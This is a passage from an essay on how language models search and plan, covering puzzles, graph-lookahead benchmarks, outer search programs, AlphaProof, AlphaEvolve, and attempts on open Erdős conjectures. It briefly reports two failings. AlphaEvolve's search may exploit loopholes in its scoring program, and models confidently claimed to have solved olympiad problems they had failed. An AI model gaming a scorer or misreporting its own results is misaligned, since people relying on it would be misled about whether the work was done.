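A model that fails with ten disks may therefore still be able to work out the solution. Lawsen (2025), in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen takes this as evidence that the models can reason about the puzzle. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered one.

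The original study also found that models given the solution algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same size. The researchers saw this as especially damaging, because following instructions should be easier than devising a solution. But if knowing exactly what to do doesn't help, the bottleneck is carrying out the steps, and the puzzle is a poor test of whether the model can search.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of this kind of failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves. On move 23, it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It continued from that illegal position for another 40 moves, then reported at move 63 that it had finished.

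Small random errors don't fully explain the results in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would come equally late on average in both cases. The model may have handled the larger puzzle differently, or shortened its output to save space.

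The river-crossing puzzle is closer to a test of search. Actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, a known result from an older puzzle with the same rules. An ordinary program can confirm this for six pairs, because 12 people and a boat can be on the two banks in at most 2^13 = 8,192 ways. A model's failure to solve these cases is therefore not evidence of a weakness.

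However, this objection doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and typically made an illegal move after about four. There are at most 128 ways to place six people and a boat, so neither the length of the answer nor the size of the state space was a serious obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, the failures are some evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on familiar solutions.

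Later models have written plans well beyond the original length limits. Without tools, GPT-5 wrote a plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the ten-disk solution. The collapse at a few hundred moves was therefore specific to the models of early 2025. Letting a model write and run a program makes long answers much easier to produce, but it then tests the model and the program together.

### Accuracy as lookahead grows

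Lookahead measures how far a solver must explore to know which first move is right. This makes it a better measure of how much search a problem needs than the number of moves in the solution. Saparov's small transformers had trouble learning to search as graphs grew. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used lookahead to test commercial models.

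Some existing tests are easy for current models. On the hard part of NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems, o3-mini found correct paths 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96% of the time. These graphs have many nodes, but so many edges connect them that the average lookahead is below about 1.8.

The researchers then generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. In one task, the model read a list of edges and had to write a whole path to the goal. In the other, it read each edge as a sentence with invented words, such as "if someone is imuack then they are detmi", and had to give only the next step of a proof.

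| Task | Lookahead at which reasoning models collapsed | Accuracy after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| write a path through a list of edges | about 100 to 200, or sooner with more branches | close to zero |
| give the next step of a proof in words | about 16 to 32 | about what guessing would achieve |

The accuracy of models without long reasoning dropped sharply on smaller problems. The researchers could afford only a small test of o3, at lookaheads of 300 and 512. o3 wrote a correct path 10% of the time with two branches and never with more than two.

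The next-step task needs only one short answer, so the answer's length can't explain these results, though it might explain those in the Tower of Hanoi. R1 and o3-mini also rarely reached their token limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased.

But models sometimes fail to find the path for reasons other than search. The researchers also tested chains, where every node has only one edge to follow. Accuracy still fell on long chains, though later than on graphs with two branches. When the prompt listed a chain's edges in order, all the models were nearly perfect. The researchers see this as a limit on reasoning, but it suggests to me that much of the difficulty was in finding the right edge in a long, shuffled list.

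R1's traces support this interpretation. In 20 cases, R1 wrongly said that no path existed. It overlooked a needed edge partway along the path in 15 of them and missed one of the start's branches in the other five. In two of the 20, it also invented an edge. After missing an edge, it usually explored the remaining branch correctly and reached a sensible conclusion from incomplete information. Even rare oversights such as these add up over a path of hundreds of edges.

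Graphs with larger lookaheads also have longer prompts, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the number of edges constant and varying only the lookahead. An ordinary breadth-first search program has no trouble with either large lookaheads or long inputs.

To find out how many real problems lie beyond the point of collapse, Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in several large graphs, including one built from Wikidata, an online database of facts. In the Wikidata graph, about 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, so nearly all fell within the range that reasoning models handled well. But by their count, one question about how many asteroids astronomers found between two others would take 177 steps in Wikidata.

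Mathematical proofs are more of a concern. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real proofs, the median length was 16 lines and a quarter of the proofs had more than 32, about the length at which accuracy on the next-step task collapsed. Models also got worse at finding a deliberate mistake as these proofs got longer, although the data was noisy.

However, the number of lines in a proof doesn't measure how much lookahead it needs. A proof can have 30 lines of routine algebra that involve almost no choice, or three lines that depend on an idea few people would think to try. The graphs also differ from proofs because the prompt lists every possible step, while a mathematician has to come up with the steps.

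## What is gained when a program runs the search?

As the previous section showed, models failed on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when they had the exact procedure, and DeepSeek-R1 missed paths because it overlooked edges in a long list. Ordinary programs rarely fail in these ways, so many systems use an *outer search program*, ordinary code that runs a search and calls a language model to propose or judge steps. Other systems have the model write the code, or use a program only to check the model's answers.

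The Game of 24 shows how these designs differ. In this puzzle, described earlier, the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. A state is the list of numbers left, and a move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. The goal is a list containing only 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

### The model proposes and rates each step

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose moves from a state and then rate each resulting state as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Their program kept the five best-rated states at each level and discarded the rest. This is a *beam search*, a breadth-first search with a limit on the size of the frontier.

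Here is part of such a search, starting from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The last column gives the true answer, which GPT-4's ratings are meant to predict.

| Move | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes |
| after 10 − 4, 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | no |
| after 10 − 4, 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | yes |
| finally, 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | goal reached |

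The ratings act as a heuristic. GPT-4 produces them by trying a few combinations or judging that the numbers are too small or too big. The ratings don't have to be perfect, but if GPT-4 wrongly rates every promising state as impossible, the program may discard those states and can't return to them.

The researchers tested 100 fairly hard puzzles.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| one chain of thought | 4% |
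| a direct answer, revised up to ten times after being told it was wrong | 27% |
| 100 chains of thought, counting a success if any is right | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per level | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states per level | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains of thought failed at the first move, for example by starting with 4 + 9. Tree of Thoughts did much better even when it kept only one state, because GPT-4 could compare several moves before committing to one. Keeping more states made the search less vulnerable to mistakes in the ratings.

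### The model writes the rules once

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, calculated that Tree of Thoughts could call the model 60 times for one puzzle, 15 times to propose moves and 45 times to rate states. They proposed Thought of Search, which calls the model a few times to write a successor function and a goal test as code, then leaves the search to an ordinary program.

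In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote a correct successor function, but its first goal test checked only whether the first number in the list was 24. This would cause no error with 4, 9, 10 and 13, because no two of them make 24. But with 1, 1, 4 and 6, the program could multiply 4 by 6, add the two ones, and stop at the list 24, 2, with the 2 left over. The user asked how many numbers a goal state should contain, and the model corrected the test.

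Breadth-first search can then solve the original puzzle without the model. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results, because order matters in subtraction and division. That makes 36 states after one move, including 6, 9, 13. Each of these states has up to 18 successors, and each state with two numbers has up to six, so there are at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states. The program reaches 4, 6 on the second level and 24 on the third.

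Katz and colleagues generated five versions of the successor function and ran each on all 1,362 puzzles in the collection that Yao and colleagues used. Every version solved the 1,361 puzzles that have a solution and correctly reported that the other has none. Each run took 3.6 to 6.9 seconds, about as long as one call to GPT-4. At 60 calls per puzzle, Tree of Thoughts would need up to 81,720 calls for the same collection.

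The published version, *Thought of Search* (2024), reports 100% accuracy on four kinds of problem with only a few calls to the model, while the methods it compares against needed hundreds of thousands. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 needed an average of 2.2 calls for the Game of 24 and 3.8 for Blocks World. These calls produce code for a whole kind of problem, so new puzzles of that kind need no more calls.

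In the original method, a person had to find the bugs in the code. Cao and colleagues used automatic tests instead, such as checking that the goal test rejects the list 24, 1. For each of five kinds of problem, GPT-4o then averaged between 2.0 and 5.8 calls. Nearly every model they tested produced fully accurate code for each kind in at least one of five attempts.

The bugs Cao and colleagues found were mistakes in how the code modeled the problem. In Blocks World, code from several models didn't check that the robot's hand was empty before it picked up a block, so a block it was already holding could vanish. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B's code checked for walls but not for other boxes, and it solved none of the test problems. Bugs like these are much easier to find in code than in a network's activity. But they acknowledge that code can pass all their tests and still be wrong. People also still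 had to decide how to represent a state.

A search can be infeasible even when the code is correct. Five starting numbers give about 274,000 states, and six give over 24 million. According to *Thought of Search*, a project web page by Cao, Katz and colleagues, about 32 numbers would give more states than there are particles in the known universe. A program also needs a heuristic to search spaces that large.

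### The model guesses a whole answer

In another design, called LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan and other programs called critics check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, describes a loop in which the critics send the problems they find back to the model, which then tries again.

For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might first suggest 4 × 9 − 13 + 10. The critic calculates that this is 33 and rejects it. The model might then suggest 4 × (10 − 4), which makes 24, but the critic rejects it for using 4 twice and leaving out 9 and 13. If the model next suggests (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), the critic accepts it and the loop ends.

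This design is useful when checking an answer is easier than writing a full set of rules for a planner. The Game of 24 success rates above, 27% for revised answers and 49% for 100 chains of thought, give a rough idea of its value. Neither fully tests LLM-Modulo, because a critic can report what is wrong with an answer.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A method is *sound* if every answer it returns is correct. A successor function is sound if it returns only legal successors, and complete if it returns all of them.

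| Design | When is it sound? | When is it complete? | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | if a program checks the final answer | no general guarantee | many for each puzzle |
| Thought of Search | if the successor function and goal test are sound | if both functions are also complete and the program uses a complete search | a few for each kind of puzzle |
| LLM-Modulo | if the critics are sound | only if the model eventually proposes a correct answer | at least one for each guess |

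Of these designs, only Thought of Search can prove that a puzzle has no solution, provided that the state space is finite and its code is correct. LLM-Modulo can keep rejecting wrong guesses forever. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a later study of LLM-Modulo, notes that the method's completeness depends on whether the model can generate all the candidates that might be relevant.

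Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, explains why Tree of Thoughts lacks the usual guarantees of a standard search algorithm even when it uses one. When a model writes each step in ordinary language, the number of possible next steps grows exponentially with their length, so the program can consider only a sample. Expanding the same state twice may also produce different successors, but most completeness proofs assume the successors will be the same. Levin tree search's d/π limit from the second section could still apply, but only to solutions made of steps the model has proposed.

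A* also loses its guarantee of finding a lowest-cost path when it uses these ratings. A language model usually estimates how promising a state looks, not its distance from the goal, and the estimate can exceed the true remaining cost. None of the systems in Sharon's survey calculates a heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. But Sharon notes that language models can write heuristic functions as code, which could fill this gap and help Thought of Search with larger puzzles.

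Recognising a repeated state can also be difficult. In the Game of 24, calculating 10 − 4 and 13 − 9 leaves the same numbers whichever is done first. A program that stores the remaining numbers can detect this, but one that stores the model's written steps has two different texts and may explore both. For essays or informal arguments, there may be no exact way to decide whether two texts describe the same state.

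Sharon also compares building an answer step by step with repairing a complete one. Repair lets a model take the whole answer into account, but the model can keep making small changes to a fundamentally bad idea. A tree search can return to an earlier choice, but it has to evaluate partial answers before they are complete. LLM-Modulo has the same weakness as repair unless the model starts over.

The Game of 24 doesn't require a language model during the search, because a short program can list and check every move. Calling a model adds expense and errors. A model could be much more useful when there are too many moves to try, as in searches for proofs and programs.

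### Searching for proofs with AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for proofs in Lean. A state consists of the statements AlphaProof still has to prove and the assumptions it can use. A move is a *tactic*, an instruction to prove a statement or reduce it to simpler ones. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one tactic could split the problem into cases where n is even and where n is odd. Another could introduce an intermediate lemma, and because the lemma can be any statement, a state has infinitely many moves.

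AlphaProof works in a loop:

1. A neural network suggests tactics for a state and estimates how much work remains.
2. A tree-search program uses these suggestions and estimates to choose what to try next.
3. Lean applies the tactic and returns the new state, or an error if the tactic doesn't work.
4. The program updates its estimates and continues until it has a complete proof or runs out of time.

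AlphaProof's search differs from the search in the jug puzzle because some moves create several tasks that must all be completed. For example, if AlphaProof splits a proof into cases where n is even and where n is odd, it has to prove both.

AlphaProof's network learned by reinforcement learning on millions of statements in Lean, training on successful proofs from earlier attempts. Much of AlphaProof's skill is therefore amortised search, like that of the chess network Leela. It still searches when it gets a new problem, and for hard problems it can also generate variations and train on those before returning to the original.

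At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. But people first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours each.

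Lean checks that each proof is valid, the outer program explores alternatives, and the network makes the search feasible by suggesting a few useful tactics out of infinitely many. Language models have also reached this level without combining an outer program with a formal checker. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in 2025 with proofs in ordinary language. People had to grade those proofs, whereas Lean can check formal proofs automatically.

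### Searching for programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. A person provides a starting program and another program that scores candidates, for example by their speed or the quality of their results. In each round, AlphaEvolve chooses some programs from a population of candidates and asks language models to change them. It then runs and scores the modified programs, and keeps useful ones for later rounds.

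In this search, each state is a program and each move is an edit. Keeping a varied population of programs helps because the best one so far may be a dead end, while a weaker one may contain an idea that works well after a few more edits. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible program, and it often has no goal test because the aim is to keep improving the score.

One task was to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications when applied twice. AlphaEvolve searched for improvements to a program that itself searches for multiplication methods, and the improved program found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

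Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. The company reported practical gains, including a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

These results show that language models can propose useful changes in spaces far too large to list. But if the scoring program contains a loophole, the search may find programs that exploit it instead of solving the problem. The method also works only if a program can measure progress quickly enough to score many candidates. A mathematician with a promising but incomplete idea for a proof may have no such way to measure progress.

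### What navigation tools add

In AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, a program decides what to explore. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) left that decision to language models but gave them tools for moving around a graph. They tested models on ten 10×10 mazes, each with a known route of at least 15 steps. Models without tools received the whole maze in the prompt, while models with tools could ask which cells were open next to a given cell and request the connected path through the cells they had visited.

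| Model | Mazes solved without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| o3-mini and o4-mini | 10 of 10 each | not tested |

The tools carry out much of the search, although Ghandi and colleagues say that they contain no pathfinding intelligence. One tool supplies the legal moves and marks visited cells, and another assembles the path. Each cell also comes with its straight-line distance from the goal, which is a heuristic. The model only has to choose the next cell and decide when to go back.

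The two reasoning models solved every maze without the tools, so the tools made up for something the other models lacked, at least on small mazes. The researchers then used random graphs with meaningless names and asked 120 questions at each graph size, such as which nodes a path can reach or how many nodes have a certain property.

| Nodes | GPT-4.1 with tools | GPT-4.1 without tools | o4-mini without tools |
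|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 18% | 49% |
| 150 | 28% | 29% | 38% |
| 200 | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| 500 | 27% | 11% | 4% |

With tools, GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed as the graphs grew, probably because it could look up a few nodes at a time instead of reading the whole graph. o4-mini did best on small graphs, but its accuracy fell sharply on the largest, even though the whole graph fitted in its prompt. The larger graphs also had more types of node and link than the 100-node ones, so size wasn't the only difference.

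Even with the tools, GPT-4.1 still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong, including all those that asked it to count nodes or links. It failed some questions because it gave the answer in the wrong format. The researchers didn't test the reasoning models with tools, so we can't tell whether the tools would have prevented o4-mini's collapse.

### Knowing the method but not using it

A model may have learned a search method but fail to carry it out. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a 3×3 board. The task was to get from one arrangement to another in as few moves as possible. There are at most 9! ÷ 3! = 60,480 arrangements, so breadth-first search is easy for a computer.

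When given the puzzle directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed an illegal move, and pieces vanished and reappeared in its diagrams. When asked about the mistake, Claude corrected the description but kept an illegal move. Four other models each made at least one illegal move. GPT-4.5 claimed its 30-move solution was the shortest, but an online solver found one with 15 moves.

The author also asked Claude how to solve this kind of puzzle before giving it a specific example. This time, Claude named a suitable algorithm. When given the same puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution.

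Claude could write a correct successor function and search program, but it didn't when it first saw the puzzle. The general question seems to have prompted it to choose a method before looking for moves. The author sees failures like this as evidence that language models don't generalise well enough to handle real novelty, because the models apply familiar patterns without checking that they fit. The failure does count against Claude's ability to choose a method for itself, but Claude was able to model the puzzle after a small hint. The test was also informal and used models from early 2025.

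### Does the success belong to the model?

One objection to crediting the model is that the people who built the surrounding system may have done the hard part. How much they help varies a lot from system to system.

| System | Where legal moves come from | What decides where to look | What keeps track of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | the model's proposals | the model's ratings and the researchers' program | the researchers' program |
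| Thought of Search | code written by the model | an ordinary search program | an ordinary search program |
| AlphaProof | the network's tactics, which Lean applies | the network's estimates and the search program | the search program |
| GraphWalk's mazes | the researchers' tool | the model, with distances supplied | the researchers' tools |
| Claude with code | code written by the model | code written by the model | code written by the model |

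We can measure the model's contribution by replacing it with something simpler. A short program that moved to the unvisited neighbour closest to the goal, and backtracked when stuck, would solve every maze in GraphWalk, so success with these tools requires very little from a model. But if we replaced AlphaProof's network with a program that tried tactics at random, the search would almost never prove a difficult theorem in a reasonable time. The network therefore contributes much more to AlphaProof's results, although it couldn't guarantee a valid proof without Lean.

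The case for crediting the model is strongest when it writes and runs its own search code. To do this, it has to turn the rules into states, moves and a goal test, which is half of the first section's definition of general reasoning. It also chooses the search method, and using a computer to carry out that method counts against the model no more than using paper counts against a person. We would normally say that someone who wrote a program to solve the sliding puzzle had solved the puzzle.

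But solvers for the Game of 24 and sliding puzzles are common online, so the model could have memorised the code, as with the Tower of Hanoi programs. GPT-6 Astra's program for the maze game with guards is better evidence, because Astra had to discover the rules by playing and so is less likely to have memorised a solver.

It seems fair to credit a model with the parts of a search it supplies without being told how. By that standard, Claude gets credit for modelling the sliding puzzle, but not for realising that it needed a search program. Its success with code doesn't show that it can search in a forward pass or in written reasoning. The difference between searching with code and searching without it matters most for problems that are hard to turn into code. A program can search a sliding puzzle exactly, but a model planning a research project has to decide what the options are and which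 are better, and it may have no exact rules to give a program.

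## What limits language models when the states cannot be listed?

A solver can list every legal move in the Game of 24, but it cannot list every possible step in a proof. Unsolved mathematical problems are therefore a good test of search in an infinite space. They also rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, because nobody has written a solution for a model to learn.

### Sixty-eight open problems

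The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, some minor and some central to whole fields. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

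A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works without human help or internet access, but it can run code and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

In the benchmark run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more. This table covers all five successes.

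| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved none of the other 63. It tried 56 of them between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts.

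Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works, using sets it built from a sequence of matrices with determinants approaching zero. Matrices don't appear in the question, so Astra had to introduce them itself.

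The benchmark results were soon out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Adamczewski works, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

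OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat that claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean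 proof by late November. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

We can't work out a reliable success rate from this release. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one family may answer several questions, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the problems are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, in which case it could have picked questions that suited its methods. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

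Unreported failures are a general problem with claims about AI and mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi points out that leaving out failures also makes solutions look cheaper than they are. Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost between $47 and $1,384 each. With the failed attempts included, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

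Astra's failures are hard to interpret because all we know about most of them is that the budget ran out. Some may have nothing to do with search. A model could find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean because the argument uses a known theorem that nobody has added to Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case from another Erdős problem, where an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. In other failures, the model may have failed to think of the step it needed, misjudged which ideas were promising, lost track of what it had tried, made a mistake, or spent its budget on a hopeless approach.

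### Steps that the model is unlikely to propose

When a state has infinitely many possible moves, a language model will probably miss the right one unless it gives that move a reasonable probability. A single unlikely step can make even a guided search infeasible, as the figures for Levin tree search showed.

Researchers often measure this limit with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

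pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, they sample more than k attempts and calculate what share of the possible groups of k contains a success. Astra solved conjecture 548 in one attempt out of three, so its estimated pass@1 is 33%. Two of the three possible pairs include the successful attempt, so its pass@2 is 67%. (These are very rough estimates, since the budgets and setups varied.)

Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning affects pass@k. It might teach a model new solutions, or it might only make the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The original model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. After reinforcement learning, these rates are 90% and 0.1%.

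| Attempts per problem, k | Original model's pass@k | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 57% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the original solves more problems given enough attempts, because the trained model almost never uses the unusual approaches that the hard problems need.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that this training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but that training on a stronger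 model's written reasoning seemed to add new solutions.

One reply is that the original models may have guessed some of the answers. Many mathematics tests check only the final number, and a model with hundreds of attempts can reach it by luck or faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition problems however many attempts the two models had. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the results in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

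Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. Yang, Huang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can create a search procedure from rewards alone, but in a very simplified transformer. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, small networks became better at mentioning the right move without searching any deeper.

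The two sides are partly describing the same change at different scales. Suppose a proof has 20 difficult steps, and training raises the model's probability of writing each one from 0.3 to 0.9. The model already knew every step, so training has only sharpened its choices. But its probability of writing the whole proof rises from about 3 in 100 billion to 12%, so it can now find a proof that it almost certainly wouldn't have found before in any realistic number of attempts. Sharpening does harm when it lowers the probability of a step that some problem needs.

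Astra's results were close to all or nothing. Ten of its 14 successful attempts were on conjectures 74 and 126, which it solved every time, and it never solved 63 of the others. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of conjecture 126, so Astra wasn't repeating one memorised proof. For most of the unsolved conjectures, a few more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped. A better source of proposals might have helped, since at least 12 of the 63 had solutions by the end of October.

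Every solver that can't try every possibility has this limit, including people. A language model's proposals depend on its training, so it may neglect a step that is unlike anything in the literature. But we can't tell from the Erdős results how often this happens. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods, and that experts need time to tell whether a solution contains a new idea. Newer models have clearly pushed this limit back, though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from scale and how much from training.

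### Judging unfinished work

Lean can check whether a step in a proof is legal, but not whether it helps complete the proof. Counting the statements left to prove doesn't help much, because splitting a problem into cases increases the count even when it is the right step.

A solver can also test a lemma on examples before trying to prove it, but a false lemma can pass many tests. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A solver that checked only the first 40 cases might spend a long time trying to prove that the formula always gives a prime. Lean would accept this lemma as a subgoal and reject every attempted proof, without indicating that the lemma is false.

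One remedy is to estimate how much work remains, as AlphaProof's network does. The network learned to do this from earlier proof attempts, so its estimates are probably least reliable on problems that need an unfamiliar idea. AlphaEvolve avoids the difficulty only where a program can score an imperfect answer, which is rarely possible when a problem asks for a general proof.

Without a formal checker, models have had trouble judging even finished work. Marcus's *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* describes a March 2025 test in which researchers gave several leading models the USA Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of the contest. None scored above 5%, yet the models always claimed to have solved the problems. The researchers noted that human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded.

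First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research, gave a similar result in February 2026. According to Scientific American, the organisers found that AI systems could produce confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in the second round got six or seven of ten basically right. The two rounds used different problems, so their scores don't measure the improvement exactly.

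The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts shows why early detection matters. One paper's error invalidated a construction that two others built on, so a single bad judgement led to the loss of three results. OpenAI says an internal audit found the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Lean catches errors of this kind, but only in what someone has written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different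 proofs.

People can't reliably score half-finished ideas either, and mathematicians can spend years on an approach that fails. Language models have been more prone than people to confidently present failed work as finished. Formal checkers have largely solved this problem where models can use them, and training has probably reduced it elsewhere, but neither provides a general way to measure progress towards a proof.

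### Keeping track of the search

A language model that searches alone must keep its frontier and visited states in its context, the text it can read at one time.

Suppose the context holds a million tokens and each proof state takes 300 to write down. The context then has room for about 3,300 states. If the model considers ten moves from each state, a breadth-first search behaves like this.

| Depth | States generated so far | Tokens needed to record them |
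|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 110 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 333,000 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 3.3 million |

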